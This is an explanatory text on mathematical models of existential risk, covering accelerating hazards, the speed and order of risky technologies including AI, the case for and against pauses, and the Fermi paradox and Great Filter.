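Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe in the World with Exponentially Growing Technologies*, expect the hazard to rise very quickly. They start from Sotos's formula but let the number of capable actors grow exponentially, because equipment such as DNA synthesis machines keeps getting cheaper. In further versions of the model, each actor's technology also becomes more dangerous over time and new types of threat appear.

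In one illustration, each actor has a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the number of actors doubles every two years. The probability that a catastrophe has happened rises from 1.4 percent to 98.7 percent within ten years. Shovelain and Turchin called this period the "dangerous decade" and thought it could begin as early as the 2020s.

The paper is an unfinished draft that includes doubts about some of its own equations, and this calculation exaggerates the speed of the rise. The formula multiplies the number of actors by 2.7 every two years instead of doubling it, and it assumes that the current number of actors was present in every past year. With both errors corrected, the rise from 1.4 to 98.7 percent takes about 16 years, which is still very fast. Lowering each actor's probability tenfold would delay it by less than seven years.

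A more serious problem is that these calculations leave out improvements in defence. If defenders halved each actor's chance of success every two years while the number of actors doubled, the hazard would stay constant. If they reduced that chance faster, the hazard would fall. The model shows what happens when defenders fall behind, but gives no reason to think that they will.

Shovelain and Turchin also consider what might stop the acceleration. One possibility is a global system that licenses access to dangerous technology. Another is a smaller catastrophe that halts technological progress before a larger one becomes possible, though the series would resume once the survivors rebuilt.

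### Why the present threats may not be the last

Thorstad's main objection does not require danger to accelerate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge his complaint that supporters of the time of perils hypothesis have mostly asserted it without a strong defence. Those who think existential risk is high usually say that new technologies have given people unprecedented power to destroy. Future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk could be higher later. Thorstad sees no reason to think that today's dangerous technologies or reckless leaders will be the last.

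Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to manage its power. Thorstad replies that neither explains how growing wisdom would reduce risk enough. His example is political unity. A country with 5 percent of the world's people that joined a world government would have twenty times as many people to protect, and so a stronger reason to reduce existential risk. But he thinks the risk needs to fall by much more than a factor of twenty.

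He also warns that risk might fall for a while and then rise again. In the race between safety and catastrophe above, the civilisation had an 83 percent chance of reaching safety. If the danger returned every 10,000 years with the same odds each time, the civilisation would have a 48 percent chance of surviving four dangerous periods. To survive indefinitely, it would need the danger to be smaller each time it returned, or to stop returning.

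Thorstad adds that few quantities in nature rise, fall almost to nothing and then stay there forever, so the hypothesis should start with a very low probability. This argument is less convincing, because a risk that was tiny for most of human history, jumped in the twentieth century and then stayed high for thousands of years would also be unusual. General expectations about how quantities behave cannot settle the matter, so both sides need to explain what will raise or lower the risk. Thorstad deliberately sets aside one such explanation, in which advanced AI takes over managing existential risk.

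A civilisation can have a fair chance of lasting survival even if the series of threats is unlikely to end. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that it faces only ten threats, each with a 5 percent chance of destroying it, and a 70 percent chance that such threats never stop. It has about a 60 percent chance of surviving all ten threats but no chance of surviving an endless series, so its overall chance of lasting survival is 30 percent of 60 percent, or about 18 percent.

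### What a quiet period shows

A long interval without new threats does not necessarily mean that the series has ended. Even if threats continue to arrive at random, once every 80 years on average, the chance that a 50-year period has none is $e^{-50/80}$, or 54 percent.

The table shows how much a quiet period should raise an observer's estimate of the chance that new threats have stopped for good, assuming that they otherwise still arrive every 80 years on average. One observer starts with an estimate of 50 percent and the other with 10 percent.

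| Years without a new threat | Chance of this if threats continue | Probability that they have stopped (from 50%) | Probability that they have stopped (from 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54% | 65% | 17% |
| 100 | 29% | 78% | 28% |
| 240 | 5% | 95% | 69% |
| 400 | 0.7% | 99% | 94% |

The evidence is weaker still if nobody knows how often threats arrive. Suppose the average interval is equally likely to be 40 or 160 years. If threats continue, the chance of a 240-year gap is then 11 percent rather than 5 percent, because such a gap is not unusual at the slower rate.

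Some threats also go unnoticed, as the danger from CFCs did for about 40 years. If every threat took 40 years to discover, 50 years without a discovery would mean only that no threat appeared between 90 and 40 years ago. If threats still arrive every 80 years on average, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one has appeared in the last 40 years and is still undiscovered.

Survival so far is weak evidence too, as it was for nuclear weapons. FBK Magazine reports Bostrom's view that humanity has avoided drawing a black ball through luck rather than care or wisdom. If one ball in a hundred were black, a civilisation would have a 37 percent chance of drawing a hundred balls without finding a black one, but catastrophe would be certain if it never stopped drawing.

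## How the speed and order of arrival change exposure

A civilisation may have little control over how many dangerous technologies it eventually meets, but it can influence how soon they arrive, how quickly it counters them and which comes first. Let $p_i$ be the step risk of threat $i$, the chance that its arrival alone causes a catastrophe. As before, the threat then carries a hazard of $h_i$ per year for the $w_i$ years until a defence works. Leaving out background risk, the probability of surviving the whole list is

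$$S = \prod_i (1-p_i)\times\exp\left(-\sum_i h_i w_i\right).$$

The formula does not include dates, so a change in speed matters only if it alters the step risks, the hazards or the lengths of the windows.

### Speeding up threats, defences or both

In the earlier series of ten threats, a new threat appeared every century and stayed open for 20 years at a hazard of 0.2 percent a year. The table adds a step risk of 1 percent for each arrival and varies the speeds.

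| Change | New threat every | Years each stays open | All ten closed by year | Chance of surviving all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 years | 20 | 920 | 61% |
| Everything half as fast | 200 years | 40 | 1,840 | 41% |
| Everything twice as fast | 50 years | 10 | 460 | 74% |
| Defences alone twice as fast | 100 years | 10 | 910 | 74% |
| Arrivals alone twice as fast | 50 years | 20 | 470 | 61% |
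| Arrivals alone ten times as fast, separate defenders for each | 10 years | 20 | 110 | 61% |
| Arrivals alone ten times as fast, one team for all | 10 years | 20 to 110 | 200 | 25% |

When arrivals and defences both speed up, the whole gain comes from the faster defences. Faster arrivals remove the safe intervals between threats, but they don't change the sum of $h_i w_i$ until threats compete for defenders. If a single team handles every threat, as in the queueing model of limited capacity, the tenth threat waits 90 years before work on it starts.

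Doubling the speed of everything slightly lowers the civilisation's chance of surviving the first hundred years, from 95 to 94 percent. It is still exposed for a fifth of the time, but it now takes two risky steps in the century instead of one. The faster pace helps in the long run because the civilisation reaches the end of the list of threats in half the time. If the list of equal threats were endless, it would lead to catastrophe at either speed.

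Defences may also be harder to speed up than threats. Faster computers can shorten the time it takes to design a vaccine, but testing whether it works in volunteers still takes months.

### Counting risk by technology level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a similar result without dividing the danger into separate threats. In their basic model, the level of technology, $A$, sets the hazard and passes each value once as it rises, so they can add up cumulative risk by technology level instead of by year:

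$$\int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^\infty \delta(A)\,\frac{1}{\dot A}\,dA.$$

Here $\dot A$ is the speed of progress when technology is at level $A$, so $1/\dot A$ is the time civilisation spends there per unit of technology. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level without changing the hazard there, so it cannot increase the risk from any level or the total risk.

Suppose that technology passes through three stages of 100 years each, with hazards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.05 percent a year, and that the hazard afterwards is negligible. The cumulative hazard is 0.45, and the chance of survival is 64 percent. At twice the speed, each stage lasts 50 years, so the first century also includes the more dangerous second stage. The chance of surviving that century drops from 90 to 82 percent, but the chance of surviving all three stages rises to 80 percent. People living through the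 acceleration would see the danger increase and might reasonably conclude that speeding up was a mistake.

In the paper's numerical example, technology suddenly jumps ahead by ten years' worth of growth. The yearly hazard immediately rises from 0.1 to about 0.12 percent, but civilisation skips ten years of danger, and its chance of lasting survival improves from about 65 percent to 65.7 percent. This benefit depends on the technological gain lasting. If a boom lifts technology to a more dangerous level and a slump then returns it to its old path, civilisation faces the danger of that level during the boom and again when technology later grows back to it.

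If cumulative risk is infinite, catastrophe is certain. A temporary burst of progress cannot change that, but a permanent acceleration sometimes can. Suppose the hazard is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology grows in proportion to time, the hazard falls like $1/t$, which is too slow to keep cumulative risk finite. If technology grows with the square of time, the hazard falls like $1/t^2$, so cumulative risk is finite and civilisation has a chance of surviving.

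The case for speed is stronger when a planner can spend on safety. Besides the wealth effect behind the Kuznets curve, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a planner who expects faster growth later accepts less risk today because there is more to lose. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the trade-off in an earlier model by Aschenbrenner as larger annual risks in exchange for fewer years of risk. But it also draws on such models to suggest that if richer societies should put more weight on safety relative to growth, making progress safer may deserve more attention than making it faster.

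### When dangers speed up and defences do not

Everything so far depends on the acceleration being balanced. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it is not. Let the hazard be

$$\delta_t = A_t x_t, \qquad x_t = (1+t)^{-2},$$

where $x$ stands for policies and tools that make the world safer on a timetable of their own, whatever happens to technology. Every advance in $A$ now makes the world more dangerous. Let technology grow as $(1+t)^k$, so that the hazard is $(1+t)^{k-2}$. The area under this curve is finite if $k$ is less than 1 and infinite if $k$ is 1 or more. An acceleration that moves $k$ from below 1 to above 1 therefore lowers the chance of lasting survival to zero.

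If the hazard is divided by 100, it starts at 1 percent a year. With $k$ at 0.5, cumulative risk over all future time is 0.02, so civilisation has a 98 percent chance of lasting. In the accelerated case, with $k$ at 1.5, half of all civilisations are gone within about 1,270 years and none lasts forever. The hazard falls every year in both cases. In the accelerated case it falls to 0.1 percent a year after a century, and people alive then could easily believe that the worst was over.

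This is the extreme case of faster arrivals with unchanged defences. Treaties, institutions and habits of caution are plausible examples of $x$, since a faster economy does not obviously make diplomats agree sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that policy may respond to technology, as it does in their model with a planner, instead of following a fixed timetable. The disagreement is then about how quickly governments respond.

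Defences could fall behind even if they depend on the same resources as the dangers. In the online discussion of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the 2019 draft that preceded the joint paper, a commenter cites two arguments for this about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks. Wei Dai had argued that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI and was receiving less effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that work on unsafe AGI is easier to divide among many people and benefits more from extra computing power. If either is right, increasing resources across the board would bring unsafe AGI forward by more than safe AGI.

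*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of growth and extinction risk from AI, includes a case in which nobody mitigates the danger. The hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so when consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rises by the same amount each year. Catastrophe is therefore eventually certain at any rate of growth, but doubling the rate would shorten the median time to catastrophe by about 30 percent.

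### Risky steps and the safest speed

Another commenter on the 2019 draft compared the problem to crossing a fixed distance in the rain. A runner gets less wet than a walker because the rain has less time to fall on them. The commenter then imagined drops hanging motionless in the air, which a runner and a walker would hit in equal numbers. At least in the simplest case, falling rain corresponds to state risk and hanging drops to step risk.

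Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for other cases by making the hazard proportional to $\dot A^{\zeta}$. The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how the danger of developing new technologies changes when more of them are under way at once. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard by $2^\zeta$ and halves the time, so the total step risk along the same path changes by a factor of $2^{\zeta-1}$. If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference. If ζ is 2, perhaps because hurried laboratories cannot learn from one experiment before starting the next, the total doubles. If ζ is 0.5, it falls by 29 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also find that acceleration can lower the total even when ζ is somewhat above 1, because a planner who anticipates growth may restrain dangerous experiments.

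In 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner mainly asked whether an acceleration lowers risk, and concluded that it typically does unless policy fails badly or speed is itself dangerous. In the abstract of the December 2025 version of the paper, they instead ask which speed minimises risk, and find that it is typically above zero and "may easily be high". A society that develops technology below this speed could accelerate and have both more consumption and less risk. They also criticise earlier studies for assuming that a society that stops developing technology is perfectly safe.

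2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business executives, quotes an explanation of the new result. If ζ is above 1, faster growth raises step risk but lowers state risk, so an intermediate speed can be best. The best speed is never zero if there is any state risk, because a civilisation that stands still accumulates state risk forever.

The best speed may nevertheless be slower than today's. The next table compares two invented civilisations with ζ = 2. At today's speed, both have a cumulative risk of 0.4 and a 67 percent chance of survival. Three-quarters of the risk is state risk in one civilisation and step risk in the other.

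| Speed compared with today | Survival if three-quarters is state risk | Survival if three-quarters is step risk |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 5% | 36% |
| Half | 52% | 70% |
| The same | 67% | 67% |
| Double | 70% | 52% |
| Four times | 62% | 29% |

The safest speed is about 1.7 times today's for the civilisation that mostly faces state risk and 0.6 times today's for the one that mostly faces step risk. 2PM concludes from the paper that slowing down usually makes collapse more likely, but the result it quotes rules out only a permanent standstill. Whether to speed up or slow down depends on the mix of state and step risk, which nobody has measured.

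### Would a halt be safe?

Aschenbrenner has argued against stopping progress since his first draft, where he wrote that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. In *Securing posterity*, an essay in the magazine *Works in Progress*, he calls stagnation the risky choice and growth the path to safety. He argues that if progress stopped now, people would remain advanced enough to destroy themselves and too poor to care enough about safety, and a nuclear war or environmental catastrophe would eventually follow.

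A permanent halt to technological growth is always fatal in the basic model, because every level of technology carries some hazard. Growth that keeps slowing down can also be fatal. With the parameters of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, civilisation has any chance of lasting only if its potential consumption grows faster than the fifth power of time.

The longer a halt in all progress lasts, the more it reduces the chance of lasting survival. In the same example, a ten-year pause would lower that chance from 65 percent by less than one percentage point, and a century-long pause would lower it to about 59 percent. A permanent halt would reduce it to zero, though for roughly the first three centuries the halted civilisation would be more likely to be alive than one that kept growing through the peak of the danger. Its chance of surviving 100 years would be 90 percent, compared with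 86 percent for the growing civilisation. Its chance of surviving 1,000 years would be a little over a third, compared with two-thirds.

A participant in a later forum discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suggests that if risk is low now and a high peak lies ahead, stagnation might be better than climbing the "risk mountain". In the basic model, this argument fails for a civilisation that hopes to last millions of years, because even a low hazard eventually adds up to more risk than the mountain. The argument is much stronger if the far side of the mountain is not safe. In that case catastrophe is certain at any speed, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's expected life.

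Critics mainly object to how the model treats the hazard when growth stops. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's draft imagined a halt of 1,000 years. In the model, the risk of extinction would build up throughout, but the commenter expected the hazard to drop close to zero because nobody would be inventing new dangers. To support this, the commenter started with Ord's estimate of about a 19 percent risk from human causes over the next century, then removed unaligned AI and unforeseen technologies and reduced the share for engineered pandemics. That left between 0.3 and 4 percent.

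A reply pointed out that Ord's figure covers a century in which he expects much of the danger to come from later inventions. The current risk might be only 1 percent per century, mostly from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles. A halt would then lower it to perhaps 0.8 percent, which is within the commenter's range of 0.3 to 4 percent. The commenter compared the risk after a halt with the dangers a halt would avoid, while the reply compared it with the danger today. At 0.8 percent per century, civilisation would have an even chance of lasting about 8,700 years.

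The two sides disagree about whether defences would keep improving during a halt. Another reply suggested that people who expect a halt to be safe may be imagining that safety research continues while everything else stops. In that case, the hazard could fall to zero in Aschenbrenner's model too. In the later model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the same variable brings new dangers and makes society rich enough to pay for safety, so halting it freezes both.

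Suppose two threats are open today, with a combined hazard of 0.2 percent a year, and eight more are still to come, each with a 1 percent step risk followed by 20 years at 0.2 percent a year.

| | What happens to the two open threats | Chance of lasting survival |
|---|---|---|
| Everything halts | They stay open forever | 0 |
| New threats stop, work on defences continues | Defenders close both after 50 years | 90% |
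| Progress continues | Defenders close both after 25 years, and the other eight threats follow | 64% |

The second row assumes perfect defences. If they let through 1 percent of the original hazard, civilisation would still end eventually, but it would have an even chance of lasting about 30,000 years. The row also assumes that people can finish the defences without inventing anything that creates a new threat. Governments could dismantle nuclear weapons with existing technology, and filtering the air in buildings mostly takes money and effort. But a defence against every engineered pathogen probably requires new biology, some of which could help attackers.

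*Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, part of a series of posts on Aschenbrenner's draft, raises a further ambiguity about whether danger comes from knowledge or production. A civilisation that knew how to build nuclear weapons or advanced AI but never did so seems fairly safe. If the danger comes from production, a halt in research would still leave existing arsenals and laboratories operating, while a ban on particular kinds of production could reduce the hazard without stopping research.

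### Which technology comes first

The order of threats matters if an earlier technology can help people survive later ones. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives the example of advanced nanotechnology, which could build dangerous devices molecule by molecule. If people first built a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, and it shared their aims, it could help them handle nanotechnology safely. They would then have to survive only the arrival of superintelligence. If nanotechnology came first, they would have to survive both.

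In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) estimates the stakes using Ord's figures for this century, which are one in 30 for engineered pandemics, one in 30 for unforeseen human-made risks and one in 50 for other human-made risks. These total about 8 percent if the risks are independent, compared with Ord's 10 percent for AI. McAleese treats them all as step risks, although engineered pathogens also carry a state risk.

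If people had to survive all the other technologies and then AI, the total risk would be about 18 percent. If AI came first and an aligned superintelligence removed every other danger, the total risk would be 10 percent. This reduction of almost 8 percentage points is an upper bound, because some of the other technologies might arrive before AI whatever anyone did.

McAleese objects that hurrying AI would leave less time to make it safe. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research removes about one percentage point. He acknowledges that both guesses are very uncertain. On his figures, bringing AI forward by eight years would cancel all the benefit of putting it first, and bringing it forward by ten would raise the total risk from 18 to 20 percent.

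The same figures can justify delaying AI. McAleese adds up the state risks from nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural disasters to about 0.003 percent a year, some 300 times less than the risk he thinks a year of safety research removes. If those were the only other dangers, he argues, it would make sense to wait as long as the research remained useful. Risky technologies other than AI shorten the wait. Their 8 percent risk, spread evenly over the century, is about 0.09 percentage points a year, so delay would no longer reduce total risk once a year of safety research removed less than that.

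Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard of 0.1 percent a year is more than 30 times McAleese's figure for state risk, but only a tenth of the yearly benefit he assigns to research, which he guesses is one percentage point. His conclusion therefore depends much more on that guess than on the size of the state risks. If the true benefit were 0.05 points a year, waiting would increase the total risk even on his own estimate of the other dangers.

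A delay can also change the threat. McAleese worries about a "hardware overhang", in which computers become so cheap and powerful during the wait that many groups can build a superintelligence as soon as anyone can. Small groups might have no safety staff, and many competitors would find it harder to agree on precautions. In Sotos's terms, E would be large from the first day. Slowing hardware development would reduce this problem but would require many more companies to cooperate.

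### Building the defence first

The order of arrival can be improved without speeding up anything dangerous. Bostrom calls this differential technological development. Under the definition McAleese quotes, it means slowing down harmful technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from nature or from other technologies.

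If a defence takes 20 years to develop and work starts when the threat appears, the civilisation is exposed for 20 years. Starting 12 years earlier cuts the exposure to 8 years, and starting 20 years earlier prevents it. Delaying the threat by 12 years also cuts the exposure to 8 years, provided that defenders work during the delay. If they don't, the exposure still lasts 20 years but starts later.

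On McAleese's figures, keeping AI on schedule and postponing the other risky technologies until after it would reduce the total risk from 18 percent to 10 percent, without losing preparation time, which is the main drawback of bringing AI forward. Also postponing AI by five years would lower the total to about 5 percent. He doubts that countries could coordinate well enough to delay every risky technology, but he thinks a shorter delay to AI might be worthwhile even if they could not hold back the others.

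Trammell and Aschenbrenner hold the order of technologies fixed, so their result does not count against a policy that changes the order. They suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce the risk from pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

Research that helps defenders is hard to tell apart from research that helps attackers, as in Sotos's example of genetic disease. A method for designing vaccines quickly may also show how a pathogen could escape them. Air filters and protective equipment are easier to classify, because they give an attacker hardly any help.

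### Limits on speed

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how a government should restrain a company that gains more than society does if a technology turns out well, or loses less if it turns out badly. Nobody knows at first whether the technology is harmful, and its expansion cannot be undone. People learn about it by using it on a larger scale and by waiting, since some side effects take years to appear.

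Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a rule that caps how far the technology may expand in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. The government sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. A company may know more than the government, and if it chooses to stay below the cap, its caution also benefits society. If its private interests push it to go further, the cap stops it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however its interests differ from society's within the limits of the model. With a finite number of technology levels, it is also the only rule with this guarantee that a government would have no reason to abandon later.

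These results mainly concern learning. In a short extension, Koh and Sanguanmoo let a harmful technology become safe over time, as researchers develop defences or governments pass laws. This happens no faster, and perhaps more slowly, when the technology is in wider use, so limiting the speed of adoption gives people time to develop defences as well as to gather evidence. Suppose a technology has an even chance of being harmful, and people find a remedy at a rate of 10 percent a year while its use is limited but only 2 percent a year once it is widespread. After ten years, the chance that it is still harmful would be 18 percent with limited use and 41 percent with widespread use.

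In this model, the only downside of waiting is that the technology's benefits arrive later. The model includes no other threats that persist during the wait, so it leaves out the state risk that makes stagnation dangerous in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's analysis. A speed limit on one technology could also delay defences against another. Limiting AI, for example, might delay vaccines that AI was helping to design.

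*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents a model of AI development that includes both the danger of waiting and the benefit of research. In this model, slowing down without improving safety can only increase total risk, because each extra month adds state risk. Safety research produces knowledge that lowers both kinds of risk for every later system.

Gan's example uses numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the chance of permanently losing control of AI at 75 percent during 18 months of full-speed development. Other forecasters give much lower figures. In the example, a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, lowers the risk to 40 percent. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to produce that figure, so it is not evidence that a pause would work so well. The example does show that the benefit comes from the knowledge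 gained during the pause, which reduces the cumulative risk of the following 18 months from 1.39 to 0.49. Waiting adds only 0.018 to cumulative risk, because the first systems are still weak.

If research were half as productive and the risk at full speed were still 75 percent, the pause would leave a risk of about 57 percent. If nobody learned anything during the pause, the risk would rise slightly, to 76 percent. Researchers might have better methods during a later pause, but it would come too late to protect against the earlier systems.

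Gan also considers a company that devotes its first year entirely to safety and then follows its original development schedule a year late. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so it can repeat the early part of the schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for further safety research. This could reduce the risk to 8 percent even if research were only 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. The company's customers would lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise receive over five years.

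A rival that does not slow down limits how long any company can wait. Gan assumes that the leading developer can wait about a year, and asks whether a regulator could promise to keep the delay within that limit and the monthly hazard below about 5 percent. No rule could guarantee both if safety research might be less than 57 percent as productive as in the example. Nobody has yet measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

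## What a series of threats implies for the Fermi paradox

Other technical civilisations, if there are any, may face a series of threats much like ours. Sotos built his model partly to explain why astronomers have found no sign of them. His explanation works only if the threats continue for a very long time and almost no civilisation escapes them.

### The Drake equation and the Great Filter

In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake proposed a formula for N, the number of civilisations in the Galaxy that can communicate across interstellar distances at any one time:

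$$N = R_*\, f_p\, n_e\, f_l\, f_i\, f_c\, L.$$

Here $R_*$ is the number of stars that form each year, $f_p$ is the share of them with planets, and $n_e$ is the average number of planets suitable for life around each of those stars. The next three factors are the shares of such planets on which life appears, then intelligence, then a technology that can communicate. L is the average number of years a civilisation communicates.

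The factors before L multiply to give a birth rate, B, so the equation reduces to N = BL. If one civilisation appears per century and each lasts 1,000 years, about ten exist at any time.

The birth rate of civilisations is very uncertain. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) puts the product of the three astronomical factors at about 0.1 a year. Astronomers often assume that the three biological and social factors also multiply to about 0.1, which gives one new civilisation per century, but biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. Even if every suitable planet produced a civilisation, N could not exceed 0.1L. *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* (2020) uses this ceiling.

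Sagan thought L was even more uncertain. According to *The Drake Equation at 60* (2021), some early supporters of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) expected as many as 99 percent of civilisations to destroy themselves long before they could contact Earth. The astronomer Iosif Shklovskii, who wrote an early book on the subject with Sagan, eventually gave up on SETI for this reason.

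The physicist Enrico Fermi is said to have asked where everybody was. The Galaxy is about 10 billion years old, and radio signals can cross it in about 100,000 years. *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy* (Rahvar and Rouhani, 2026) estimates that a large fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could explore the Galaxy in as little as a million years. If civilisations are common and some last, one should have reached us or become visible by now. The Fermi paradox is that we have seen no sign of any.

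Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, lists nine steps from a suitable star system to a civilisation that spreads across the universe. Humanity is at the eighth. Since nobody has visibly completed the ninth, at least one step must be extremely improbable, and Hanson calls this obstacle the Great Filter. It may lie behind us, for example in the origin of life, or ahead of us. Evidence of life elsewhere would be bad news because it would suggest that the early steps are easy and the later ones hard.

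### Sotos's limit on the number of civilisations

Sotos places the filter ahead. To find N, he adds up the survivors from each past year. Civilisations appear at a rate of B per year, and a share $e^{-EPy}$ of those born $y$ years ago still exists. If they have been appearing for $w$ years, then

$$N = B\int_0^w e^{-EPy}\,dy = \frac{B}{EP}\left(1-e^{-EPw}\right) < \frac{B}{EP}.$$

The number of civilisations that exist at once rises towards B/(EP) and almost reaches it after about 10/(EP) years. With one birth per century and a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the number stays below ten. Other causes of silence, such as a nearby supernova, would lower it further.

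Sotos suggests that SETI could also put an upper limit on the hazard. He writes that if searches showed that no more than a certain number of civilisations exist, EP would have to be less than B divided by that number. This is the wrong way round. Finding at least 100 civilisations would put the average hazard below 0.01 percent a year at the same birth rate, but finding few or none would set no upper limit.

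The limit also assumes that the hazard never falls. Suppose each civilisation faces a 0.1 percent risk of destruction each year for 1,000 years and is then permanently safe. Ten million civilisations would have appeared in the past billion years, and about 3.7 million of them would still exist, instead of the fewer than ten implied by the limit. Even if 99 percent had destroyed themselves, as the early SETI supporters feared, 100,000 would remain.

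### One civilisation in 10^24

Sotos's boldest claim is that only one civilisation in 10^24 survives after about 80 times the LD50. The visible universe has roughly 10^24 stars, so that survival rate would leave about one civilisation even if every star had produced one. The arithmetic is correct, because each LD50 halves the number of survivors and 80 halvings reduce it by a factor of about 10^24.

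In his example, a million actors (E) each have a one in a billion chance per year (P) of ending civilisation. This gives the same hazard as his main example, 0.1 percent a year, and the same LD50, about 700 years. Eighty times that LD50 is 56,000 years. He adds that only one civilisation in 10^42 would last 100,000 years, although his formula gives a figure closer to one in 10^43.

For only one civilisation in 10^24 to survive, the cumulative risk must reach about 55, which takes an exposed time of 55/(EP). The next table shows how many survive if the threats end sooner, assuming the hazard in Sotos's example and that each threat stays open for 20 years.

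| Exposed time before the threats end | Number of threats | Share of civilisations that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 50 | 37% |
| 5,000 years | 250 | 0.7% |
| 18,400 years | 920 | one in 100 million |
| 55,300 years | about 2,760 | one in 10^24 |

If the series ends after 1/(EP) years, 37 percent of civilisations survive, which is too many for the series to act as a filter. Sotos's explanation requires a very long series, and his hypothetical million years of successive attacks would be more than enough. But if general defences or a limited supply of dangerous inventions ended the series after 50 threats, the Fermi paradox would need another explanation, so a time of perils that ends soon is a rival hypothesis to this kind of filter.

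The full 10^24 is probably more than the paradox requires, because most stars may never have had a civilisation. If one civilisation arose per century, the Galaxy would have produced about 100 million in 10 billion years. If one in 100 million survived, about one would remain, and the series of threats would need to last only a third as long as for 10^24.

A higher hazard also shortens the series. At 3 percent a year, the hazard in Sotos's 2021 paper, 55/(EP) is about 1,840 years, or 92 threats of 20 years each. In his most extreme example, a thousand actors each have a one in a thousand chance per year of ending their civilisation. Fewer than one civilisation in a billion would then last 25 years, and a filter of one in 10^24 would take only about 55 years.

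Safe intervals lengthen the total time without changing the exposed time required. If a civilisation is exposed for a tenth of the time, Sotos's 56,000 years become 560,000. That is still short compared with the age of the Galaxy, so safe intervals alone do not refute his explanation. But they raise his limit on N tenfold, from ten civilisations to a hundred in the example above.

### When civilisations differ

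Sotos gives every actor the same P. He writes that any spread of P around the same average would lower survival, so his survival times are the best case. This is true of differences among actors within one civilisation, but the effect is tiny unless an actor is very dangerous. If 10,000 actors each have a P of one in 10 million, the civilisation has a 99.90005 percent chance of surviving a year. If one actor carried the whole risk, the chance would be 99.9 percent. Sotos points out that a single actor who is certain to act reduces the survival time to almost nothing.

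Differences between civilisations have the opposite effect, and it is enormous. The most dangerous civilisations end early and the safest remain, so the average hazard among survivors keeps falling even if no civilisation becomes any safer. Suppose the hazard $h$ varies between civilisations according to an exponential distribution with mean $m$, in which low values are common and very high ones rare. The share that survives $t$ exposed years is then

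$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{m}e^{-h/m}\,e^{-ht}\,dh = \frac{1}{1+mt}.$$

The same average appears in research on why people and animals prefer immediate rewards to later ones, where the hazard is the risk that a promised reward never arrives. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* credits the result to Sozou's *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (1998).

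At eighty times the LD50 calculated from the mean hazard, $mt$ is about 55, so the surviving share is one in 56, or about 2 percent, instead of one in 10^24. Less variation in the hazard would still raise the surviving share greatly. The table uses gamma distributions, which include the exponential, with the same mean hazard of 0.1 percent a year.

| Standard deviation of the hazard, relative to its mean | Share that survives 55,300 exposed years |
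|---|---|
| 0 (all civilisations identical) | one in 10^24 |
| 10% | one in 10^19 |
| 50% | one in 48,000 |
| 100% (exponential) | one in 56 |

A few exceptions would be enough to leave some long-lived civilisations. If one civilisation in a million had a hundredth of the usual hazard, about one in 1.7 million of all civilisations would survive for 55,300 years. Sotos quotes Bostrom's two conditions for a technological filter: virtually all advanced civilisations discover the technology, and the discovery leads almost universally to disaster. Because there might be so many civilisations, "almost universally" has to be taken very strictly.

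The limit on N also no longer holds when hazards vary between civilisations and EP is replaced by its average. If one civilisation arose per century for 10 billion years, and their hazards were exponentially distributed with an average of 0.1 percent a year, about 160 civilisations would exist now instead of fewer than ten. More than half of them would be over a million years old.

Balbi and Ćirković (2021) warn in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* that very different situations can produce the same average L. They find that the technosignatures, or signs of technology, that we could detect are mostly the longest-lasting ones. If 99 civilisations in 100 lasted 1,000 years and the other lasted a billion, the average would be about 10 million years, though no civilisation would have a lifetime near that. At any moment, nearly all existing civilisations would be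 long-lived ones.

Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, apply Lindy's law to the lifetimes of signals that need energy and maintenance. The law is a rule of thumb that the longer a technology has lasted, the longer it can be expected to continue. Exponentially distributed hazards produce a version of the same law. If the mean hazard is 0.1 percent a year, a civilisation that has survived 10,000 exposed years has an even chance of surviving another 11,000.

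Older civilisations might also be safer because a long-lived species has presumably developed traits that improve its odds of survival. *Contact Inequality* (2020) mentions this objection to assuming a constant hazard, but makes the assumption for simplicity.

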